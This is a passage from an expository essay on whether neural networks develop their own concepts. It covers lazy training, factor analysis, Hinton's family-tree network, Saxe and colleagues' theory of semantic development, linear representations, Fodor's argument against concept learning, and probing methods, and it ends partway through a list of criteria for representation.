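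Boge attributes the difference partly to networks being universal approximators. Votsis (2025) describes the theorem behind this phrase in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations*. Roughly, a sufficiently complex feedforward network can approximate any continuous function to any desired degree of accuracy. Boge thinks this flexibility makes it meaningful to say that a network learns, whereas a more restricted formula is merely fitted.

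But methods with fixed φs can be universal too. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval to any accuracy, and regression can fit a polynomial by using x, x², x³ and so on as the variables.

Gaussian kernels are another example. This method places a bell-shaped bump on each training example xᵢ, and fitting chooses the height aᵢ of each bump:

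f(x) = Σ aᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

With enough bumps, this formula can also approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. In the lamp task, suppose we choose γ so that each bump falls to half its height at a distance of 1. We get the right answer in all four cases if we give the bumps on the two one-lamp cases heights of about 2.22 and the other two heights of about −1.78. With both lamps on, for instance, the output is −1.78 × (1 + 0.25) + 2.22 × (0.5 + 0.5), which is 0 apart from rounding.

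One of these bumps peaks when both lamps are on, but only because that case was in the training data. The method would have put a bump there for any task. Fitting set the bump's height but did not affect what it responds to. According to the textbook chapter, features this generic can fit any training set but often do poorly on new data, because they assume little more than that similar inputs have similar answers.

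Universality isn't necessary either. A network with only two hidden units is far from universal, yet training can give it a unit for "both lamps on". The deciding factor is whether training changes the φs. Boge mentions other ingredients, including a loss function that resembles an agent's aim and evidence that people can interpret some hidden units. That evidence supports his claim that networks develop proxies, but it doesn't explain how they can.

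This also casts doubt on one of Boge's replies to the referee, who had asked about a support vector machine that separates dogs from non-dogs. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes, using the training examples closest to the boundary. Boge replied that a support vector machine is a kind of shallow neural network, so it could conceivably develop proxies, even for things it wasn't trained to classify, such as ears and tails, but said he knew of positive evidence only for deep networks.

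A kernel machine with a standard Gaussian kernel has no intermediate unit that training could turn into an ear detector. *Feedforward Deep Networks*, an earlier draft of the textbook chapter, groups kernel machines with linear regression because the nonlinear part of both is fixed in advance. Calling the kernel machine a shallow network doesn't help much, since even linear regression is a network with one linear unit, which is how *Shallow Networks and Shallow Learning* writes it.

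### Networks whose features barely change

A deep network can also behave like a regression with fixed features. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls it "lazy training" when a network fits its data while its weights hardly change.

Suppose a unit has an incoming weight a and an outgoing weight b, both starting at 1. The network's output for an input of 1 is s(ab − 1), where s is a fixed scale, so the output starts at 0. The correct output is 1. If s = 1, training must raise ab to 2, and both weights rise to about 1.41. If s = 1,000, ab only has to reach 1.001, and both weights rise to about 1.0005. The output is correct either way, but the unit hardly changes at the larger scale.

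When all the weights stay this close to their starting values, a linear approximation describes the network well:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + Σ sᵢ(x)(wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)

Here w₀ is the list of starting weights, and sᵢ(x) is the slope of the output with respect to weight i at the start of training. The slopes serve as the φs. They can depend on the input in complicated ways, but they come from the random starting weights, and training only sets their coefficients. Nobody designed these features individually, but they aren't self-developed either, because they didn't arise in training.

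Chizat and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a small network trained to imitate another network with three hidden units. With small starting weights, the small network's units moved until they matched the directions of those three units. With large starting weights, it fitted the training data almost perfectly, but its units moved only slightly and did not match the three directions. In a version with 100 input dimensions, the error on new data grew as the starting weights got larger.

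They then trained two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the results with published figures for methods that don't learn their features.

| Method | Accuracy on training images (%) | Accuracy on new images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary training | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| VGG-11, lazy training | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.4 | 91.0 |
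| ResNet, lazy training | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Random features | not reported | 84.2 |
| Features designed in advance | not reported | 82.3 |

Lazy training did much worse, and Chizat and colleagues concluded that it is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. But the size of the gap is misleading, because the lazy networks did badly even on the images they had trained on. Their fixed features were hard for gradient descent to use. Other researchers had reached 77.4 per cent with a lazy network designed to avoid this problem, and random features came within six percentage points of an ordinary VGG-11. High accuracy on a task like this is therefore weak evidence that a network has developed its own features.

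Lazy training matters in theory because very wide networks tend towards it when their starting weights are set in the usual way. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu proved that, for a broad family of ways to scale the weights and learning rates, a network in the limit of infinite width either learns features or behaves like a kernel method with fixed features, but never both. It doesn't learn features under the standard scaling, but they found simple modifications that make it do so.

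They applied this to Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. In the fixed-feature limit, the vectors for large American cities and for states were essentially random. In networks that learned features, the cities and states formed separate groups, which became more distinct as the networks got wider. Nobody had labelled the names as cities or states, and the grouping depended on a choice about scaling that had nothing to do with geography.

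### Is factor analysis a counterexample?

Statisticians also have methods that create variables. Votsis distinguishes feature selection, which keeps the most useful variables a modeller supplies, from feature extraction, which makes new variables from them. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the weighted sums of the original variables along which the data vary most.

Factor analysis is especially close to what networks do. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 to explain why pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. In the simplest version, a pupil's score on test j is

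xⱼ = λⱼf + eⱼ

where f is a factor that nobody measures, λⱼ says how strongly the test depends on it, and eⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that test. If all the scores have the same average and spread, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The only positive solution is λ₁ = 0.9, λ₂ = 0.8 and λ₃ = 0.7. The analyst can then estimate f for each pupil and use it to predict other things, such as how the pupil will do at work.

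The factor f came out of the fitting. Nobody defined it, measured it or supplied labels for it, and the analyst may name it "general intelligence" only afterwards. The analyst chose the tests, the number of factors and the linear form, but a network's designers make similar choices. With several factors, the analyst can rotate them without changing how well the model fits, just as someone can rotate the features in a layer without losing information.

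This makes Boge's contrast between networks and probability distributions harder to defend. A common version of factor analysis fits a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the data, which he mentions as something that wouldn't develop even a proxy. He could reasonably reply that f isn't a proxy until someone shows that it functions as a concept, but that requirement applies equally to a hidden unit. If hidden units can be self-developed, it is hard to see why factors can't be.

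Factor analysis can develop a much narrower range of features than a neural network can. In the lamp task, the two lamps are uncorrelated across the four cases, so they have no common factor. Even if they had one, a weighted sum of the two inputs couldn't separate "exactly one" from "both" and "none". Training also shapes h₂ to suit a particular task, whereas factor analysis only summarises the correlations among the observed variables.

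One method can be gradually extended into the other. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If all its units are linear and it is trained to minimise squared error, it can at best keep the same information as principal component analysis. Adding nonlinear hidden layers makes it a deep network that can extract properties no weighted sum of its inputs could express.

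Even socio-economic status isn't always entirely handcrafted. Survey researchers often measure household wealth by applying principal component analysis to data on possessions, such as a refrigerator or a bicycle. The researchers choose which possessions to include and name the index, but they calculate each item's weight from the data.

### How much did people supply?

In the exam regression, people supplied the variable itself, so fitting only had to find its coefficient. With an image classifier, people supply labels. If they label thousands of photographs "dog", they specify the property that the "dog" output should respond to, but training still has to find a way of detecting it. A hidden unit that responds to ears is self-developed if nobody labelled ears. Even so, labels can make some hidden features very likely. ImageNet, the best-known collection for training image classifiers, has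 a standard set of 1,000 classes, more than 100 of them dog breeds, so a network trained on it is likely to develop detailed features for dogs.

Designers constrain a network's features when they choose its architecture, but they don't name the features. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small detectors across the whole image, which makes it easy to learn features that respond to an edge or an ear wherever it appears. Choosing an architecture specifies less than naming a variable does, because the same architecture can learn about tumours or galaxies if it is trained on different images.

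The label a language model learns to predict is the next piece of text, so nobody has to mark which sentences are ironic. But people wrote the training text, and many of them discussed irony by name. If a language model developed a feature for irony, its designers wouldn't have specified it, but those writers would already have drawn the distinction. Such a feature is undesigned in a weaker sense than one for a property that no person has ever noticed.

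Rewards vary in how much they specify. Suppose an automatic door with a camera receives a reward whenever it opens for a person and a penalty whenever it opens for anything else. This is almost the same as labelling people. If the reward instead depended only on heating costs and complaints, the door might still learn to distinguish people from dogs, and perhaps people approaching from people walking past. Those features would depend much less on the designer's categories.

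Concept bottleneck models are networks in which designers deliberately specify the intermediate features. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. The network first predicts a list of properties that people have chosen, and then uses only those predictions to reach its answer. To identify a bird, it might first estimate the colour of the wings and the shape of the beak. Training needs labels for these properties as well as for the species, and its loss can combine the two:

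loss = (error on the species) + λ × (total error on the named properties)

The number λ sets how much weight the named properties get. A unit for wing colour in such a network is between the regression's variable for socio-economic status and an ordinary hidden unit. People specify what the unit should respond to, but the network has to calculate its value from the pixels. If the value is wrong, a user can correct it, and the network will recalculate the species.

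A named unit can carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the unit for wing colour outputs 0.9 for some birds with black wings and 0.8 for others. The network may have learned to encode the background of the photograph in that difference, because the background helps to identify the species. Researchers call this leakage, and they have found it in concept bottleneck models that predicted the named properties accurately.

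## Why would training produce concept-like features?

Training can push a hidden unit towards representing a property such as *animal* if many inputs with that property should produce the same outputs. This can happen in an ordinary network even though, unlike a concept bottleneck model, it gets no labels for its hidden units.

Suppose a network has to list ten properties (breathes, moves, eats and so on) for each of ten animals, and each animal has its own input unit. Connecting every animal directly to every property would take 100 weights. With one hidden unit in between, the network needs only 20, ten into the unit and ten out of it. If the network has fewer hidden units than animals, some animals have to share a unit.

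Gradient descent tends to find the shared arrangement because it adds up the corrections from all the examples. The corrections from all ten animals push the weight from the hidden unit to "breathes" in the same direction, so it grows about ten times as fast as a weight that helps with only one animal. Once the unit raises the output for "breathes", the error passed back through it also strengthens the weights from the animals to the unit. If an eleventh animal comes to activate the unit, the network will predict all ten properties for it, including ones that never appeared in that animal's training examples.

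A network without hidden units can't develop concept-like features. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, noted that such a network has no internal representation and must rely on the coding its inputs already have. If each animal and plant has its own input unit, that coding makes a canary no more similar to a salmon than to an oak.

### Hinton's family trees

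The family-tree network that answered "Victoria" when given "Charlotte" and "mother" was an early test of this idea. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians, so that Colin had the same place in the English tree as Alfonso had in the Italian one. With twelve relationship words, such as "father", "aunt" and "nephew", the trees gave 104 answerable questions, such as "Who are Colin's aunts?"

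The network had 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, and each question activated one of each. Every pair of people was therefore equally different in the input. The 24 units for people fed six hidden units, and the 12 for relationships fed another six. Both groups of hidden units fed a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person. When asked for Colin's aunts, the network had to activate the output units for both Margaret and Jennifer.

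Hinton trained the network on 100 of the questions, going through them 1,500 times. He started with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent, so only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large. This made the hidden units easier to interpret.

One of the six hidden units representing people mainly separated the English from the Italians. A second encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle one, and a third encoded their branch of the family. The input included none of these properties. Most of the other units didn't encode nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced similar patterns, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other.

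Encoding a person's generation is useful because it supports what Hinton calls micro-inferences. In these families, husbands and wives belong to the same generation, so if the first person is old and the relationship is "husband", the answer is also an old person. A unit in the central layer that detects this combination helps answer many questions.

None of the six units encoded the first person's sex, although sex is an obvious property of people. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always a woman. One of the six relationship units only predicted the answer's sex. With a word like "spouse", the first person's sex would have mattered. This supports the idea that training favours properties that reduce the loss, whether or not they are obvious to people.

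Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the four remaining questions. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. Direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favored wrong answers, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the right one. Still, eight test answers are a small sample, and the features sorted only the 24 people in the training data. Anyone new would need a new input unit and more training. Hinton suggested describing a unit by the set of people who activate it, to avoid awkward questions about whether the network understands what "old" means. In Boge's terms, the unit for generation is at best a functional concept proxy relative to questions about these two families.

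### Why broad distinctions come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies when a network learns such distinctions, using a network simple enough to solve exactly. This network has a hidden layer but no ReLU or other nonlinearity, so its output is W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the two layers of weights. Each input is an item, and the correct output is the list of its properties.

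Their items include a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. We can write this as a table of ones and zeros. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the table into patterns, each of which links some items to some properties and has a strength. The pattern common to all four items has a strength of 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. Broad distinctions are stronger because more items and properties vary together along them.

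In the network, each pattern begins with a small strength a₀, which grows towards s according to

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here t is the training time, and τ is a constant that is smaller when the learning rate is higher. We can derive the formula by treating one pattern as passing through a single weight in each layer, so that a is the product of the two weights. As in the lamp network, the correction to each weight is multiplied by the other weight. If the two weights are equal, a grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. Growth is slow while a is small, then speeds up, and then slows again as a approaches s.

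Without a hidden layer, there is only one weight for each pattern. Its strength b grows at the rate (s − b)/τ, which gives

b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)) + b₀e^(−t/τ)

This example uses τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, with s = 3 for a broad distinction and s = 1 for a finer one. The network with a hidden layer half learns a distinction at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), which is about 0.95 for the broad distinction and 2.30 for the finer one. A model with no hidden layer that starts near zero half learns both at t = ln 2, or about 0.69.

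| Training time | Broad, hidden layer (% learned) | Finer, hidden layer (% learned) | Either, no hidden layer (% learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 39 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6 | 61 |
| 1.5 | 96 | 17 | 78 |
| 2.3 | 100 | 50 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 98 |

So a network with a hidden layer goes through a period in which it separates animals from plants but hardly separates birds from fish, and in that period it makes a characteristic kind of mistake. In the example with four items, the correct value of "flies" for the salmon is 0. Learning what all four items have in common raises the network's prediction to 0.25, because one item in four flies. Learning to separate animals from plants raises it to 0.5, because one animal in two flies. The prediction falls to 0 only when the network learns to separate the canary from the salmon. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake to young children's belief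 that worms have bones. They prove that the model without a hidden layer never makes such mistakes, since each of its predictions moves steadily towards the correct value.

Suppose we teach the network that the canary has some new property, by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to a new output. How strongly the network predicts that property for other items depends on how much their hidden states overlap with the canary's. Before the network separates the canary from the salmon, it predicts the property at full strength for the salmon and at 0.21 for the oak. After training, the predictions are 0.37 for the salmon and 0.14 for the oak. The hidden layer thus plays part of a concept's role in inference, because what the network learns about one animal carries over to another, though less strongly as its distinctions get finer.

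### What the linear theory leaves out

A linear network can't solve the lamp task, however many layers it has, so this theory can't explain how a unit for "both lamps on" arises. Saxe and colleagues list other abilities that need nonlinearity, including reasoning that depends on context, working out causes, and keeping track of who did what to whom. Their solution also assumes small random starting weights, slow learning, and roughly uncorrelated inputs. The last assumption is reasonable if each item has its own input unit, but not if the inputs are pixels. The theory can handle some correlated inputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which extends the approach to ReLU networks, explains that the exact solutions require the correlations among inputs to break down into the same patterns as those between inputs and outputs.

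The order of learning does seem to hold in at least one nonlinear network. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had earlier trained one on animals and plants. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual species.

The theory also predicts the state of the hidden layer as a whole, but not the behaviour of single units. Two linear networks that start from different small weights end up with different units, but the similarities between their representations of items are almost the same. This partly answers Duede's objection that retraining a network would change what every unit contributes. If the starting weights are large, however, the similarities also differ.

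Another limitation is that the strongest patterns in a table of animals are ones people have words for partly because people chose the data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) applied singular value decomposition to counts of how often one short sequence of text follows another in the Pile, a large collection of text. Many of the patterns involved closing brackets, other punctuation and new lines. If a language model learned strong patterns first, some of its earliest features would represent typography.

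### Why would a property become a direction?

In Saxe and colleagues' theory, each distinction is a direction in the space of hidden activations. Researchers have tried to explain why the same might be true of language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, start from the way a language model calculates probabilities. It turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), and it has a vector g(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)). Therefore

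log [P(king) / P(queen)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen))

Suppose a text leaves the next person's sex open, but a man is twice as likely as a woman, whether or not the person is royal. Then "king" is twice as likely as "queen" and "man" is twice as likely as "woman", so the logarithm of each ratio is 0.69. If the two ratios agree in every text that leaves the person's sex open, then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with f(x) for all of those texts, and the two differences cannot be told apart using these texts alone.

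Real text rarely has such matching ratios, so Jiang and colleagues give another argument for texts that make the person's sex clear. On these texts, training keeps lowering the probability of the wrong word towards zero, which in effect sorts words into two classes. Gradient descent is known to converge on the direction that separates two classes by the widest margin, and this direction is the same for king and queen as for man and woman. Their proof uses a simplified loss and keeps the vectors f(x) fixed, whereas a real model learns both sets of vectors together.

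A more general result comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*. They treat concepts as hidden variables z₁, z₂ and so on, such as tense or topic, which generate the text. Under certain conditions, they show that

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(z₁|x), log p(z₂|x), …] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Suppose a change in the text raises the probability of past tense from 1 to 99 per cent and leaves everything else alone. The logarithm for "past" rises by about 4.6 and the logarithm for "not past" falls by the same amount. The activations therefore move by 4.6 times the difference between two columns of A, and they do so in the same direction whatever the text is about.

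The theorem has three conditions:

- The vectors for different next words must vary enough to span the whole space.
- The text so far must almost completely determine the values of the concepts.
- The probabilities of the concepts must differ only slightly from one next word to another.

The second condition is hard to meet. Jiang and colleagues give the example of "I am a", which could continue in many ways. Both theories also assume that the text is generated by discrete variables that people can interpret. If these variables exist, the theories can explain why a network would recover them and store them as directions. But they can't show that the variables exist, or that a network would form concepts in a domain where people have none.

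These directions may also line up only partly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider objects that are square or round and red or blue. One arrow runs from the average activations for red circles to those for red squares, and another does the same for blue objects. If shape has a single direction, the cosine of the angle between the arrows is 1. For a linear network with two layers, they find that it ends training at

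α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Each ν is the strength of the distinction that groups red squares with blue circles, divided by the strength of shape. νₓ is this ratio in the inputs, and ν_y is the ratio in the correct outputs. The distinction has the same form as "exactly one lamp is on". If both ratios are 0.25, α is 0.6. If the correct outputs give shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and α is 1. This exact result depends on strong symmetries in the data. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, the alignment rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

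How often things occur together in the training text also seems to matter. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes 2025 experiments on facts that link a subject to an object. Linear relations between subject and object tended to appear when the two often occurred together, and failed to appear when they rarely did.

### Shared structure that disappears

More training doesn't always make features more concept-like. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) addresses a puzzle about language models. A long stretch of text rarely occurs twice, so a model usually sees only one continuation of it. An existing theory predicts that if each input has a single correct label and all labels are equally common, a network will eventually place the labels equally far apart, regardless of their meaning.

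In one experiment, small transformers were trained on an artificial language with two colours and four shapes. Each input consisted of an arbitrary identification number and two specific terms, such as "dark red" and "small circle". The answer was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Under the loss, "red circle" was no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

The networks nevertheless grouped inputs by colour and shape early in training. In the largest network, the similarities after 30 passes through the data reflected how many attributes two inputs shared. By 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened, and the similarities mainly reflected whether two inputs had the same label. The change was greater in larger networks. The grouping by shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers after it had faded near the output.

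Networks with spare capacity lost the shared features sooner, which supports the idea that limited capacity encourages them. But the shared features appeared when nothing in the labels rewarded them, so a full explanation also has to cover how gradient descent changes the weights during training. Large language models may never reach the later stage, because their training text is far more varied than 800 artificial examples. According to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), researchers still do not fully understand why predicting tokens produces representations useful for so many other tasks.

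### Buckner's transformational abstraction

Empiricist philosophers asked a similar question about people. John Locke thought we form the general idea of a triangle by leaving out what differs between particular triangles. But he described the result as something neither equilateral nor scalene, and George Berkeley replied that he could not imagine such a thing.

In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that deep convolutional networks show how this kind of abstraction could work. Each stage rewrites its input in a format less sensitive to irrelevant variation, such as an object's position or angle. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction. It relies on two operations, which we can illustrate with one row of pixels.

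A max-pooling unit can respond to an edge wherever it appears in a row of pixels, even though every edge has a particular position. Suppose a detector subtracts each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbour and replaces negative results with zero. It turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks an edge, and the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 0, 1, 0. The max-pooling unit then takes the largest of the four numbers, which is 1 for both of these rows and 0 for the uniform row 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. Similarly, a unit that takes the maximum over detectors for equilateral, right-angled and scalene triangles would respond to any of them without needing a picture of a triangle that is none of these.

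Later layers combine edges into larger shapes. Paul Humphreys's *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks* discusses this process but leaves open whether the recognisable shapes researchers see are partly artefacts of the method that translates activations back into pixels.

Buckner's account explains how a general state could arise from particular examples without anyone having to imagine a general triangle. Designers build in part of the abstraction, the pooling over position, but the network has to learn in training which other differences to ignore, such as those between a poodle and a greyhound.

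### Is abstraction from similarities circular?

Edmund Husserl objected to empiricist theories of abstraction, according to which someone can acquire the concept *red* by noticing what a red square and a red triangle have in common. The red square also resembles a blue square in shape. To group it with the triangle rather than the blue square, the learner must compare the objects by colour, and so seems to need a grasp of colour already. If we explain what makes this a similarity in colour by its resemblance to earlier similarities, the same question arises about those, and so on without end. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore later argued along the same lines that similarity of content presupposes identity of content.

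The objection applies to convolutional networks if they acquire concepts by grouping similar inputs. Its supporters conclude that such networks can only approximate concepts. A thought like "this is the same dog as before" or "all dogs are animals" requires content that stays exactly the same each time it is used, and that might require a separate system of symbols.

As an objection to the process of learning, this is unconvincing, because nobody has to notice a similarity before a network can learn to respond to it. The edge detector's weights determine the respect in which it groups two rows of pixels as similar, and it doesn't need a concept of an edge to do the subtraction. Training can set these weights. If the correct outputs depend on colour, for example, weights that respond to colour reduce the loss and weights that respond to shape don't.

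Saxe and colleagues show how a network escapes a related circle. To know which things belong to a category we seem to need its characteristic properties, but to know which properties are characteristic we seem to need its members. The linear network learns both at once. Whether it succeeds depends on the coherence of the category,

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_oK_f / √(N_oN_f)

where the category has K_o of the N_o objects and K_f of the N_f properties. A characteristic property occurs in a member with probability p, and properties otherwise occur with probability q. If C is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category at all. Take 1,000 objects and 1,600 properties, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, so that the first factor is 1. A category with 40 objects and 40 properties has C = 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26, so the network can begin to pick it out, although nobody has marked its members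 or its properties.

Husserl's objection has more force as a point about content. As the brighter bulb example showed, a unit's weights don't determine what it represents. Here it could represent red, a range of wavelengths, or a resemblance to the red things in the training data. Grouping alone also doesn't enable a network to combine the same content with "all", "some" and "not". We would have to test separately whether the network can recombine that content and use it in inference.

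### Fodor's argument that nobody can learn a concept

Fodor made a more radical argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975). In a typical experiment on concept learning, a person sees objects and hears which of them are "dax". They form a hypothesis, such as "Something is dax if it is red and round", and test it on further examples. To form that hypothesis, they must already be able to think of things as red and as round. So the experiment shows how someone learns what a word means, or which things are dax, using concepts they already had.

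The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Learning a concept means forming and confirming a hypothesis about what falls under it.
2. Nobody can form the hypothesis without already having the concepts in it.
3. A hypothesis that correctly says what falls under the new concept must contain that concept, or others that define it.
4. So people can learn a concept only if they can build it from concepts they already have.

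Fodor also thought that few everyday concepts have definitions, so he concluded that most of them are innate. In later work he argued that even a complex concept like *red and round* can't be learned, since a person who can form the hypothesis already has it. He accepted that experience might cause someone to acquire a concept in some other way, but he didn't count that as learning.

Gradient descent seems to avoid the first step. Hinton's network acquired its unit for generation without testing the hypothesis that generation mattered, and neither the weights nor the slopes that changed them had to represent generation beforehand. Partway through training, a unit might respond to a mixture of age and nationality that matches no hypothesis anyone would think of.

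Hinton's network acquired features that depended on the facts in its training data and helped it answer questions it hadn't seen. Even without a hypothesis, that is much closer to learning than to acquiring a concept from a blow to the head. A defender of Fodor could say that both are mere causal processes, but a blow to the head would have the same effect whatever the family trees were like.

The architecture fixes in advance every function that the weights could produce, so the defender could also say that it already contains the concept. But being able to acquire a concept is different from already having it. Before training, no unit in Hinton's network separated the generations, and the network couldn't have used generation to answer anything. The architecture limits what the network can learn, just as Winston's list of relations limited his arch program, but limiting the possible features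 is weaker than supplying innate concepts.

Fodor's best remaining reply is that the network has acquired something less than a concept. He thought concepts must combine freely with one another, and a unit that divides 24 people into generations might not combine freely with other states. Gradient descent is therefore a counterexample to his argument only if some of the states it produces function enough like concepts.

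## What evidence would show that a network has developed a concept?

To use Hinton's unit for generation as evidence against Fodor, someone has to show that it functions enough like a concept. The claim that a network has developed a concept of dogs, or a stand-in for one, has five parts: some state in the network tracks dogs and not merely fur; the network uses that state because it tracks dogs; the state can be wrong about dogs; it arose in training; and describing it in terms of dogs explains the network's behaviour better than a simpler account would. A state can meet some of these requirements but not others, and the tests for each can give misleading results.

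### Does the state track the property or a rival?

Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 for testing whether an image network has a feature for a concept, such as basketballs. A researcher collects pictures of basketballs and random other pictures, then trains a probe to separate the two groups using the network's activations. The direction perpendicular to the probe's boundary is called the "concept activation vector". If moving the activations along this direction changes the network's answers, the researcher concludes that the network relies on the concept.

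But as Freiesleben points out, if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction might represent orange. His example illustrates an argument in Räz's *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023). People choose the pictures because they know what "basketball" means, but the probe gets only the pictures. The pictures cover a small part of the concept's extension (everything the concept applies to), and many different meanings fit them equally well.

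Measuring how much information the state carries doesn't help. The mutual information between two variables is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose 50 of 100 pictures show basketballs, all of them orange, and nothing else is orange. The uncertainty about whether a picture shows a basketball is 1 bit. A state that responds only to orange reduces it to 0, so it carries 1 bit about basketballs, as much as a perfect basketball detector.

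A better set of pictures separates being orange from being a basketball. It has 50 orange basketballs, 50 basketballs of other colours, 50 other orange things, and 50 things that are neither orange nor basketballs. On this set, the orange detector still gives 1 bit of information about whether the thing pictured is orange, but none about whether it is a basketball.

This works only for rival explanations that somebody has thought of. Some methods compare a unit with a fixed list of labelled properties and report the best match. Räz objects that the best explanation on a list can be false if the true one isn't on it, which philosophers call the "bad lot" argument. People can look at the pictures instead of using a list, but where they see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses and testing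 them on artificial pictures in which the intermediate properties also have labels. Agreement between two methods provides less support if both rely on the same photographs of orange basketballs.

Willard Van Orman Quine raised a similar difficulty about interpreting other people's words, and we don't usually conclude from it that other people have no concepts. A reasonable response is to make a comparative claim, such as that the state tracks basketballs rather than orange things, round things or sports halls.

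### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also get the right answers by learning them itself. A probe trained to label parts of speech might succeed because the network's activations distinguish verbs from nouns. But it might only learn that "walk" is a verb, to use the example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and it could learn that from any activations that identify each word.

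John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They reasoned that the network can't have learned random labels, so any success must come from the probe. The probe's selectivity is

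selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself can learn, as well as on the information in the network's representations. In labelling parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers but more selective, meaning that their accuracy dropped more when each word was given a random label instead. A simple probe's success is therefore better evidence that the network itself encodes the property.

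Selectivity can mislead too. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task gives it the same random label every time. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a task is a poor comparison for one that depends on context, because the ideal probe only needs to memorise the vocabulary. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 percentage points below its score on the real one. It was therefore the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that a network's activations can't contain the information a control task requires. Activations that identify a word do contain it, because the probe can learn which random label goes with each word.

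*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

A probe can show only that the network contains the information, however good the measure is. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment without any state that represents it.

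### Does the network use the state?

Freiesleben requires two things of a part of a network before he will say that it represents a concept:

- Coactivation: the part is active when the network receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

The criteria match the two roles he considers essential to concepts, sorting things and enabling people to do things. He criticizes attempts to match units in image networks to concepts partly because units that seem to stand for a concept sometimes fail the second criterion.

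The criteria are too weak if we read them literally. In the first lamp network, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is active whenever both lamps are on, and ablating it changes the output in that case from 0 to −2. So h₁ meets both criteria for "both lamps on". But it is also active when only one lamp is on, and ablating it makes the output wrong then too. The criteria should also require that the state is inactive when the property is absent, and that ablating it mainly damages what depends on the property rather than the network's output in general.

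Philosophers have proposed more detailed conditions. Jacqueline Harding suggested three in 2023, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies to a worked example. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four:

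- Information: the state carries information about the property.
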